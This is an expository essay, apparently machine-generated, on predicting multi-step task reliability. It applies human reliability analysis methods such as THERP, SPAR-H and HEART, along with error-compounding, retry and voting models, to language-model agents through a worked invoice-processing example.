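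*Multicomponent Latent Trait Models*, a later chapter on these methods, explains why the components have to be multiplied. Many other models add a person's abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That makes little sense if a question requires several stages to all go right, because skill at a later stage can't correct an earlier mistake. If a student translates correctly 99% of the time but does the arithmetic correctly only 30% of the time, the product is 0.30, while a model that averages the two abilities on the scale used in the formula would predict 0.87. The chapter also defines each component's success as conditional on success at the previous one, as the chain rule requires.

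Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends the approach to broad tests, such as school achievement tests, in which different questions need different components. This is similar to forecasting performance on many different jobs from one set of component scores.

Another family of models, which includes DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks. A person with all the skills required for a question answers it correctly unless they slip, while a person missing any of those skills can only guess. If the slip rate is 10% and the guess rate is 20%, their chances of answering correctly are 90% and 20%.

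DINA applies one slip probability to each question instead of one to each skill. If that probability is 10%, someone who has mastered ten skills has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question that needs all ten. The product rule, with 90% accuracy on each skill, gives 35%. Which rule better describes a language model depends on whether its errors arise separately at each step or from something that affects the whole answer, such as misreading the question.

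Bijl argues that treating mastery as all-or-nothing hides how certain the estimate is, so he describes each skill with a beta distribution. He also points out that a student who is good at every step may still fail to recognise which steps an exercise needs, so he widens the range around the product.

Bijl's usual setting changes a forecast of 0.80 to 0.75 and a forecast of 0.20 to 0.25. Pulling every estimate towards one half makes sense as a way to express extra uncertainty, but not as a way to represent an extra chance of failure, which would lower both forecasts. As evidence for his method, Bijl reports that its estimates felt accurate enough for users to accept the exercises it recommended. That is a much weaker test than comparing predicted and actual success rates, because a student might accept a recommendation based on an estimate that is ten points too high.

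### Which component to improve first

If the product rule holds, improving a component multiplies composite accuracy by the component's new accuracy divided by its old accuracy. The same gain in percentage points therefore helps most on the weakest component. Halving a component's error rate also helps most there, because the weakest component has the most errors to remove.

| Step | Accuracy now | Whole job if the step's errors halve | Whole job if the step never fails |
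|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read the email | 0.98 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Find the order | 0.95 | 0.826 | 0.847 |
| Compute the amount | 0.97 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Spot the rule that applies | 0.90 | 0.849 | 0.894 |
| Write the record | 0.99 | 0.809 | 0.813 |

Rule-spotting is the best step to improve first, even in the most extreme cases of dependence between failures. If no two failures ever coincide, perfect rule-spotting would raise accuracy on the whole task from 0.79 to 0.89. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it would raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, and perfecting any other single step would not raise it at all.

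But if the steps are independent, no single improvement will get the company to 0.95. Reaching 0.95 would take an average accuracy of about 0.99 across the five steps, so the company would also have to improve the search for orders, the calculation and the reading of emails.

The weakest step isn't always the right one to fix first. Suppose each job required the agent to read ten emails instead of one. With an accuracy of 0.98 per email, it would read all ten correctly only 82% of the time. Halving the errors in reading would raise that to 90%, a relative gain of 11% in composite accuracy, while halving the errors in rule-spotting would gain about 6%. The effort required also matters, since a clearer instruction might halve one step's errors in an afternoon, while another step might need a better model.

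### When only the final answer counts

The product rule predicts how often every step is right. A tester who marks only the final answer is measuring something else, because an agent can make a mistake and still end up with the right answer. If g is the chance that this happens in a run with at least one wrong step, then

score on the final answer = P(all steps right) + g × (1 − P(all steps right))

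Errors sometimes cancel, so the agent might miss both a £20 delivery charge and a £20 discount and still compute the right total. Lucky guesses matter more when there are few possible answers. If the invoice agent only had to answer "pay" or "hold", and runs with a mistake still gave the right answer half the time, it would be right in 90% of runs despite getting every step right in only 80%.

The difference can be large on long tasks. An agent that takes 50 steps with an accuracy of 0.95 on each would get them all right about 8% of the time. If the final answer has two options and the agent picks the right one half the time after an error, it would score about 54%. Someone who compared that score with the product baseline might conclude that the agent was recovering from its errors, when most of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

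A tester who knows g can reverse the calculation by subtracting g from the score and dividing by 1 − g. A more direct method is to read a sample of the runs that ended correctly and count how many contain a wrong step. If the score is 0.90 and 11% of the sampled runs contain a wrong step, the agent gets every step right about 80% of the time. The company should use 0.90 if it cares only about whether the payment decision is correct, and 0.80 if auditors or later systems will rely on the rest of the record.

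## Adjusting for conditions and linked errors with human reliability analysis

The product baseline for the invoice agent, 0.805, assumes that each step is as accurate in the full job as in its own test, and that failures on different steps are unrelated. Neither assumption holds for people. A control-room operator makes more mistakes when time is short, and one who has just misread a gauge will probably get the next decision wrong too. Human reliability analysis includes procedures for adjusting error rates for both effects.

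Analysts use human reliability analysis mainly in safety studies of nuclear power plants, and also in aviation and healthcare. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) cites statistics that attribute roughly 50% to 80% of incidents in high-risk industries to human error. The analysis is part of a larger safety study, called a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it. Analysts need a figure for how often operators forget to open a valve, for example, in the same form as the failure rate of a pump.

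### Error rates and recovery in THERP

The oldest widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a paper that Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described the method in a long draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983.

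The analyst lists the operators' tasks and estimates how likely each error is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. She then proposes changes to equipment or procedures and repeats the calculation to see whether they help. The calculation starts with each task's *basic human error probability*, the chance of error when it is unaffected by what happened on other tasks. Swain and Guttmann drew their figures from plants, simulators, military records, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. Their general figure for forgetting a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003.

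The analyst combines the tasks in an *event tree*. Each task splits a path into a success branch and a failure branch, and the probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches. A branch's probability can depend on what happened earlier on the path, so this multiplication follows the chain rule of probability.

In one of the handbook's examples, a technician sets up some test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instruments. A mistake in the setup, which happens one time in 100, makes all three wrong. If the technician instead miscalibrated each instrument independently one time in 100, all three would be wrong only one time in a million.

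A *recovery factor*, a chance for someone to notice the error, limits the damage. Swain and Guttmann judged that a technician who had to adjust the second instrument as well as the first would become suspicious nine times in ten and recheck the setup. A technician who was not suspicious by then would go on to adjust the third. The chance of three wrong instruments is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

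They then refined the estimate by assuming that half of the setup errors cause large miscalibrations. A competent technician would question 90% of those at the first instrument and 99% of the rest at the second. This lowers the chance of three wrong instruments to about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from small miscalibrations. Similarly, if the invoice agent misreads a decimal point, the amount will be 100 times too large and the agent may check it again. The agent is less likely to notice a missed delivery charge.

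### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann estimated the technician's suspicion directly. Where an analyst can't do that, they supply five levels of dependence between one task and the next. If e is the basic error probability of the later task, its chance of failure after a failure on the earlier task is:

| Level of dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | If e is 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|
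| Zero | e | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19e) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6e) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + e) / 2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Low dependence moves the chance of failure one twentieth of the way from e to 1, moderate dependence one seventh, and high dependence half. The formulas for success after a success have the same form, with the basic success rate in place of e.

The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how close the tasks are in time and place, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people doing them are. The level can differ by type of error. If an operator always turns a pair of switches together, forgetting one means forgetting both, so dependence is complete for that error. But if the switches turn in opposite directions, the operator can turn one the wrong way and still turn the other correctly.

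Swain and Guttmann also describe someone checking the arithmetic on a tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same order is highly dependent on the original sum, while adding it from the bottom up has low dependence. Repeating the arithmetic the next day is practically independent of the first attempt. But someone who misreads an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way again.

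These links matter far more for the chance that everything fails than for the chance that everything works. In the handbook's example, three tasks have basic error rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The dependence raises the chance of failing all three from 0.000000015 to 0.000027, about 1,800 times higher, but raises the chance of getting all three right only from 0.991 to 0.994.

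In the invoice job, moderate dependence between successive steps gives this forecast:

0.98 × 0.957 × 0.974 × 0.914 × 0.991 = 0.83

The forecast rises by only about two percentage points from 0.805. Low dependence would give 0.81 and high dependence 0.89.

Complete dependence gives 0.98, above the limit of 0.90 set by the weakest step. The formulas overshoot because they move each step's success rate towards 1 regardless of how accurate the previous step was. Swain and Guttmann expected linked tasks to have similar basic error rates, usually within a factor of three of each other, though they considered the equations valid for larger differences too. The invoice agent's error rates differ by up to a factor of ten, from 1% to 10%, so a forecaster should cap the result at 0.90.

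Dependence between errors makes a series of steps more likely to succeed, but it makes a check less effective. Suppose the agent computes the wrong amount on 3% of invoices, and a checker misses 10% of wrong amounts when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Then 0.3% of invoices get through with a wrong amount. With moderate dependence, the checker misses 23% of wrong amounts, and 0.7% of invoices get through with one. With high dependence, it misses 55%, and about 1.7% get through. With complete dependence, it misses all of them.

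This affects which level an analyst should choose when in doubt. Swain and Guttmann recommend the higher of two plausible levels, which is cautious when estimating whether a check will fail but, as they point out, optimistic when estimating whether every task will succeed. Someone forecasting the invoice job should therefore use the lower level.

Two simplifications limit how well the formulas fit an agent. First, they assume that each task is influenced only by the one immediately before it, but an agent that misreads the email in step one could copy the mistake into the record in step five. Second, they allow only positive dependence. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts this with the full range of dependence, including negative dependence, where success on one task makes error on the next more likely. This could happen when two problems share a token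 budget.

### Where the percentages came from

The percentages in the dependence formulas are a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann first set the three middle levels about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to certainty. For two tasks that each fail one time in 100, low dependence then made a double failure 25 times as likely as zero dependence did, which they thought was much too large a jump. They also considered a logarithmic scale, but its double-failure rates seemed unrealistically low. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50%, which they called interim values, and told analysts to use real data on dependence instead of the formulas wherever it exists.

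More than four decades later, analysts still use the same values, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Yang and Park show how to estimate the degree of dependence from experiments. If c is the share of attempts at the second task that fail after the first task has failed, then

degree of dependence = (c − e) / (1 − e)

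A degree of 0 means no dependence, and 1 means the second task always fails if the first does. They tried the formula on records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator.

Eight example pairs of actions had degrees of dependence between 20% and 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. This is weak evidence that THERP's values are too low, because each pair had only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 attempts, and the examples don't include pairs with no double failures.

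Yang and Park also had to assume a value for e, and took 0.001 from another method, even though the students failed some actions in a quarter or a third of attempts. This choice matters for the pair with a degree of 20%, where the students failed the second action in about one in five of the attempts in which they had failed the first. If they would have failed it that often anyway, the true dependence would be zero.

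The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since published a procedure that relies less on fixed percentages. The analyst first asks whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. If they are in between, the analyst can use a quick screening value or work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action and adjust that action's error rate accordingly.

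### Multipliers for working conditions

A *performance shaping factor* is a condition, such as time pressure or poor instructions, that raises or lowers an error rate. SPAR-H, which the NRC uses in plant risk studies, and HEART both use such factors.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* divides operator failures into diagnosis failures and action failures. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and action means carrying out a known procedure. The base error rates are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, according to *SPAR-H*, an online guide to the method. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the work is organised. Boring and Blackman explain that each rating has a multiplier, usually for normal, degraded or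 severely degraded performance, and that some factors can also reduce the error rate.

If stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis and complexity doubles it again, the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Under the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst then adjusts for dependence and checks that the result hasn't fallen below a minimum value.

Multiplying can also produce impossible probabilities. An error rate of 0.10 multiplied by 12 is 1.2. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

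adjusted error rate = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where N is the base rate and M is the combined multiplier. With N at 0.10 and M at 12, the result is 0.57. The formula multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) instead of the probability, so the result never exceeds 1.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985. Its inventor, Jerry Williams, started from the idea that every type of task has a basic probability of failure. The analyst picks the closest generic task and identifies the "error-producing conditions" that apply. Each condition has a maximum effect, which is the largest multiple by which it can raise the error rate. The analyst also judges what proportion of that effect is present, from 0 to 1. Each condition then multiplies the generic rate by

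(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

In HEART, a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors can multiply the error rate by up to 11. If the analyst judges that a fifth of this effect is present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and a generic error rate of 0.003 becomes 0.009.

Suppose poor conditions, such as a crowded prompt and badly scanned invoices, triple every error rate in the invoice job. The agent's accuracy on the five steps falls to 0.94, 0.85, 0.91, 0.70 and 0.97, and the product is 0.49. The odds formula with a multiplier of 3 gives 0.54. Either way, the agent fails on about half the invoices.

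In this example, conditions matter much more than dependence between errors. Moderate dependence raises the forecast by two points, while tripling the error rates lowers it by about 30. A company with limited time for testing would learn more by checking how its agent performs on real invoices in real conditions than by estimating how its errors are linked.

The number of shaping factors varies by method, from one to 50 or more, and Boring doubts that the longer lists have improved the forecasts. Groth (2009) notes in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* that the factors affect one another in almost every set, but that few methods allow for this. For example, an operator who is short of time is usually also under stress, so an analyst who applies a multiplier for each may count part of the same effect twice.

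### How well the methods predict people

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, another British technique. Thirty practising analysts, ten for each technique, estimated 30 error rates for which data already existed. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, and most analysts gave higher estimates to the tasks that people failed more often.

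A factor of ten is acceptable for telling whether an error happens once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000, but it is far too wide for the invoice job. Even if every error rate were off by only a factor of three in the same direction, the true accuracy behind a forecast of 0.80 could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.93. Swain and Guttmann did not claim great precision for their probabilities, which they considered adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures and for rough comparisons between plants.

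The International HRA Empirical Study compared forecasts with the behaviour of real crews in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with one another. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that 13 teams of analysts made forecasts and 14 licensed crews ran the scenarios. The NRC lists nine actions in response to a ruptured steam generator tube and four in response to a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor.

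Fourteen crews are too few to check small failure probabilities. If none of them fails an action, the true failure rate could still be about one in five, so the result can't show whether a forecast of 0.001 or one of 0.05 is more accurate. The researchers therefore mainly checked whether the forecasts ranked the actions correctly by difficulty and whether the analysts had identified the conditions that made each action difficult.

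*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a later study that used crews on the simulator of an American plant. Nine teams made forecasts, with two teams using each of several methods, including SPAR-H. Having two teams use the same method helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts applying it. The Ispra exercise had already shown that results differ between analysts. *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* (Ekanem, 2013) lists lack of consistency and reproducibility among the reasons that results vary.

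### Applying the methods to AI agents

An AI agent is much easier to test than a reactor crew. A company can run the invoice agent thousands of times and measure the error rate for each step instead of taking it from a table. It can also measure a multiplier by running the agent in good and bad conditions. If the agent fails on 5% of 300 invoices with a short prompt and 15% of another 300 with a crowded one, the multiplier is about 3, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5.3. With 3,000 invoices in each condition, the range narrows to 2.5–3.6. The company can also test a crowded prompt and a tight token budget, separately and together, to check whether their combined effect on the error rate equals the product of their multipliers.

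The company can measure dependence in the same way. Suppose it tests order-finding and rule-spotting separately on the same 1,000 invoices, with correct input for each step. The agent fails to find the order on 50 invoices and misses the rule on 100. If the errors were unrelated, about five invoices would have both. If 12 do, Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of about 16%, close to THERP's moderate level. Twelve double failures is a small number, so the true degree could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, but testing more invoices would narrow that range. This estimate covers errors that share a cause in the invoice. It doesn't include the effect of passing a wrong order on to the next step, because each test started from correct input.

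The borrowed tables of error rates are much less useful. People read gauges today much as they did in 1983, so an old error rate can still be a reasonable starting point. But a new version of a language model can be much better than the last one at arithmetic and worse at following a particular instruction, so the company would have to measure its steps again. The closest thing to a table for AI is perhaps the Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors*, an experimental web page with starting estimates of failure rates for four types of component, such as ordinary software and general language models. The estimates are meant to be updated with the component's actual performance. With only four types, a model that reads emails would have the same starting estimate as one that applies tax rules.

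Models may also be sensitive to conditions missing from lists made for people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests measuring how performance changes when an input is reworded without changing its meaning. A human operator would barely notice if a form said "amount payable" instead of "total due", but if the wording changes an agent's error rate, a rate measured on one form may not hold for another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute warns that intuitions from judging people's abilities can mislead when applied to AI systems.

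Human reliability analysts also assume that operators differ, so when one misunderstands a procedure, a colleague may not. Ten copies of the same agent are likely to share the misunderstanding, a problem the Gradient Institute discusses as "monoculture collapse". Identical copies make the forecast for a single job easier, since an error rate measured on one copy applies to all. But a company with ten copies can't count on their mistakes averaging out, and when one copy checks another's work, their errors may have high dependence.

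Much of the work applying risk assessment to AI deals with large-scale harm instead of accuracy on a task. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical risk assessment works well when engineers can specify the possible failures in advance, which limits its direct use on AI. It describes the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world, and areas of possible impact, then combine their estimates in a risk report card. The method could help assessors find hazards they would otherwise overlook, but it doesn't predict accuracy on a whole job from accuracy on its steps.

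Human Reliability, a consultancy, proposes extending the influencing factors in SHERPA, a method for predicting operator errors, to cover AI and automation. Several recent projects instead use language models to study people. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) simulates teams of operators. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) considers how models could assist analysts, and warns that without constraints the models invent assumptions about the plant and produce plausible but unreviewed numbers.

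As of October 2026, no published test appears to have checked whether THERP, HEART or SPAR-H accurately predicts the failure rate of a language-model agent. Such a test would take fewer resources than the Halden study. Researchers could measure an agent's error rate on each step, the effect of a few conditions and the dependence between steps, then forecast its accuracy on the whole job before running it several hundred times. They would also need to report the plain product of the step accuracies, because the adjustments are worth making only if they improve on that forecast.

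## Allowing for retries, checks and error correction

An agent can exceed the product baseline if it corrects its own mistakes or if the company reruns its failed invoices. A dispute about language models and long outputs is also mainly about whether mistakes are final.

### Whether small errors must compound

Autoregressive language models write one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms them. In his posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he defined e as the probability that any given token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun argued that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, so the solution is a model that isn't autoregressive.

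This is the product rule with tokens as the components. If the error rate per token, e, is 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 0.004% of the time. For 1,000-token answers to be correct 90% of the time, the error rate could be no higher than about one token in 9,500.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and impossible to correct, especially when a checker guides the model. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

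A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "wait, that's 56" has made a mistake but can still finish correctly. Suppose 1% of tokens start a mistake and the model repairs 95% of its mistakes. Only 0.05% of tokens then start a mistake that goes unrepaired, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repairs. The formula still holds if e is the rate of unrepaired mistakes, which can be far lower than the rate of visible ones.

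Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack a different assumption, that every token carries the same risk. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose a long report depends on 20 key tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, and the other tokens are almost never wrong. The report is then correct about 82% of the time, however long it is.

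This works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but their main evidence doesn't support this. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If key tokens remain 9% of a growing text, accuracy still decays exponentially. They call their model a synthesis and have not fitted its decay curves to data. They also mention that models routinely correct themselves, but their formula has no term for repair, so it doesn't show how much repair helps.

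Errors can also spread. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examined long, repetitive tasks with one right answer for each item. Errors accumulated faster than they would if they were independent, and accuracy typically dropped sharply somewhere between 10 and 300 items. That is far less text than the models can take in, so running out of context can't be the main cause. The proposed explanation is that an error at one position makes errors at others more likely, but this is a descriptive model that isn't derived from how the language models work. Neither LeCun's formula nor the standard reply to it holds for every task, so a forecaster has to measure how often a system repairs its mistakes and how often its mistakes lead to more.

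### Several attempts at the whole task

The simplest form of error correction is to run the task again. *Pass@K* is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

A single attempt at a composite task succeeds only if it gets every component right. In their work on reusing intermediate results, Liu and colleagues give an example with two components, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and two attempts. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.25, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375. If a system instead attempts each component twice and keeps the right answers, it gets each component with probability 0.75 and both with probability 0.5625. The difference, 0.125, is the chance that one run solves only the first component and the other solves only the second.

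The difference grows with the number of components. With five components at 0.5 accuracy, eight complete runs produce at least one success 22% of the time, while eight separate attempts at each component solve all five 98% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.95 per step, a 50-step task needs about 38 complete runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a 100-step task needs about 505.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every question were equally hard. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. On average, the models solved 8.2% of pairs on the first attempt and 33.3% within the maximum number of attempts (128 for seven models and 32 for the eighth). If every pair had an 8.2% chance of being solved on each attempt, 128 attempts would solve practically all of them. The comparison is rough, because the settings for generating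 answers differed between the single attempts and the larger batches, but the models evidently had almost no chance on many pairs.

On one set of multiplications in base 7 (which uses only the digits 0 to 6), one model got 14% right on the first attempt and solved 84% within 32 attempts. If the problems had all been equally hard for it, it would have solved 99%. With retries, a smaller model rose from 8% to 98% on three-digit additions in base 7, but it solved no multiplications of seven or more digits in any of its 32 attempts. First-attempt accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much retries will help.

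Pass@K also counts a success even when nobody can identify the correct attempt. If the invoice agent produces eight records and one is right, the company benefits only if it can tell which one.

### Checking each step and trying again

Checking after every step avoids repeating work that was already right. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues analyse, the model generates a result for the current step, and a check accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again from the last accepted result. If it reaches a limit of R attempts on any step, the run stops and counts as a failure.

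Two quantities determine how well this works. The *rejection probability*, ρ, is the chance that the check rejects an attempt. The *accepted-error rate*, α, is the share of accepted results that are wrong. All R attempts at a step are rejected with probability ρ^R, so the model gets past the step with a correct result with probability (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α). For N steps,

P(all steps right) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

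The result is a lower limit because ρ and α are the worst values at any step. The steps can depend on one another, but retries at the same step must be independent, so a rejected attempt must not influence the next one.

In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, two in every 10,000 accepted results are wrong, and the limit is 12 attempts per step. The chance of 12 rejections in a row is 1 in 4,096, and the formula gives a success rate of at least 0.956. With a single attempt at each step, the run would almost never finish. The procedure allows up to 1,200 attempts, but each step takes fewer than two on average, so the average total is below 200.

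Even unlimited retries would raise the guaranteed success rate only to 0.9998^100, or 98%. If 1% of accepted results were wrong instead of 0.02%, unlimited retries would guarantee a success rate of only 37%.

Retries can't lower the share of accepted results that are wrong, because every attempt faces the same check. Suppose that out of 100 attempts the check rejects 50, accepts 49 right results and accepts one wrong result, so 2% of accepted results are wrong. If the model retries the 50 rejected attempts, the check will again reject about half and accept right and wrong results in the same ratio of 49 to 1. More attempts reduce the chance of getting stuck, but only a better check or a more accurate model reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong. For a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right, no more than about one accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong.

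Requiring a result to pass several checks lets fewer errors through but rejects more attempts. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and a check passes 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. Using one check rejects about a sixth of attempts, and 2.4% of accepted results are wrong. Requiring a result to pass three independent checks lowers this error rate to 0.12% but rejects about a third of attempts. Requiring it to pass at least two of the three rejects only about one in nine, but 1.2% of accepted results are wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that checks can miss the same errors, in which case adding more of them may not help.

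They also tested what a system should pass on from one problem to the next. Four DeepSeek models solved the second of two mathematics problems 36.2% of the time when given nothing from the first, 57.2% when given its answer, and 58.3% when given its answer and reasoning.

These figures are weak evidence that reusing results helps. The two problems were mathematically separate, so the first answer should not have helped with the second. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain some or all of the gain. The scores count any correct answer to the second problem among several tries, even if the answer to the first problem was wrong, so they don't measure success on both. Liu and colleagues point out these limits and add that the experiment doesn't test their formula, because the models produced whole answers without checks on individual steps.

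### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* applies step-by-step correction on a much larger scale. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

MAKER makes a separate call to a model for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Instead of checking an answer, the system asks for the same move several times and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors go to one rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

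1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors in the whole puzzle. If an answer needed a lead of two votes to be accepted, the model would solve the puzzle about 35% of the time. With a required lead of three, it would succeed 99.9% of the time. MAKER required a lead of three and made no errors.

The required lead grows very slowly as tasks get longer, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. At the same error rate, a billion-step task would need a lead of only four for a 95% chance of success. MAKER needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, because a stronger one would have cost thousands of dollars more even if it never made a mistake.

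Voting becomes expensive if each call covers many moves, because two calls then rarely give the same answer. In the paper's cost model, with one error per 1,000 moves, asking for 10,000 moves per call would multiply the cost by about 20,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contains the full strategy, so the model only has to follow it. The model can work out each move from the current position and the previous move, every move is about equally easy, and answers are short enough to compare exactly. The designers also knew every right answer, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to study long execution. They also report early results on multiplication, where the model had to work out how to split the problem. Voting raised accuracy to 100%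 on five-digit problems and 95% on six-digit problems.

The invoice job has fewer of these advantages. Finding an order or copying an amount has one right answer, so taking the majority answer from several attempts can correct occasional errors, but if the model usually overlooks a rule, the majority answer will be wrong as well.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers call a system *parallel* if it works whenever at least one of its parts works. If each part fails with probability q and failures are independent, all n parts fail with probability q^n. For example, two pumps that each fail independently one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000.

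But two pumps may share a power supply, a design fault or a careless maintenance crew. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several parts at once. The *beta-factor model* handles this by assuming that a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable every copy:

P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If β is 0.1, two pumps both fail about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. A third pump lowers this only to 10 in 10,000, because extra pumps don't protect against shared causes of failure.

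MAKER showed signs of the same problem. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on no more than one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the system repaired badly formatted answers or accepted very long ones, so MAKER discards such answers and generates new ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones.

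One move still needed 18 votes. In the sampled wrong answers, the model read a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk, 14, for the top disk, which was 2. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14 but recorded the new position in two different ways, which happened to split the wrong votes between two candidates.

The perfect run also limits how common such shared errors can be. By the rule of three, voting probably picks the wrong answer on fewer than three moves in a million. If the model makes one error per 1,000 calls, less than about 0.3% of its errors are of a kind that voting fails to fix. That share could be much higher on a harder task.

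### Different models, same mistakes

Shared errors are common even when the votes come from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

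Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so voting may help less when it uses the best available models. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong answers instead of shared training, but both make voting less effective.

A model that checks another model's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and found that they overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts any wrong answer that it would have given itself. In a retry loop, these misjudgments raise the accepted-error rate.

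In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors probably explain much of the vote's result, although a vote can also do worse than its best member because the others are weak. If their errors were unrelated, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

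Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish gaps in knowledge, which lead to the same error on every attempt, from slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts. They cite a result in which taking the most common of several sampled answers raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. Such voting is therefore more likely to help the invoice agent with its calculation than with a tax rule it has never learned.

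### The invoice job with a second try

Suppose the invoice agent gets one retry per step, a perfect check catches every wrong result, and the second attempt is as accurate as the first. A step with accuracy p then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and the forecast is

0.9996 × 0.9975 × 0.9991 × 0.99 × 0.9999 = 0.986

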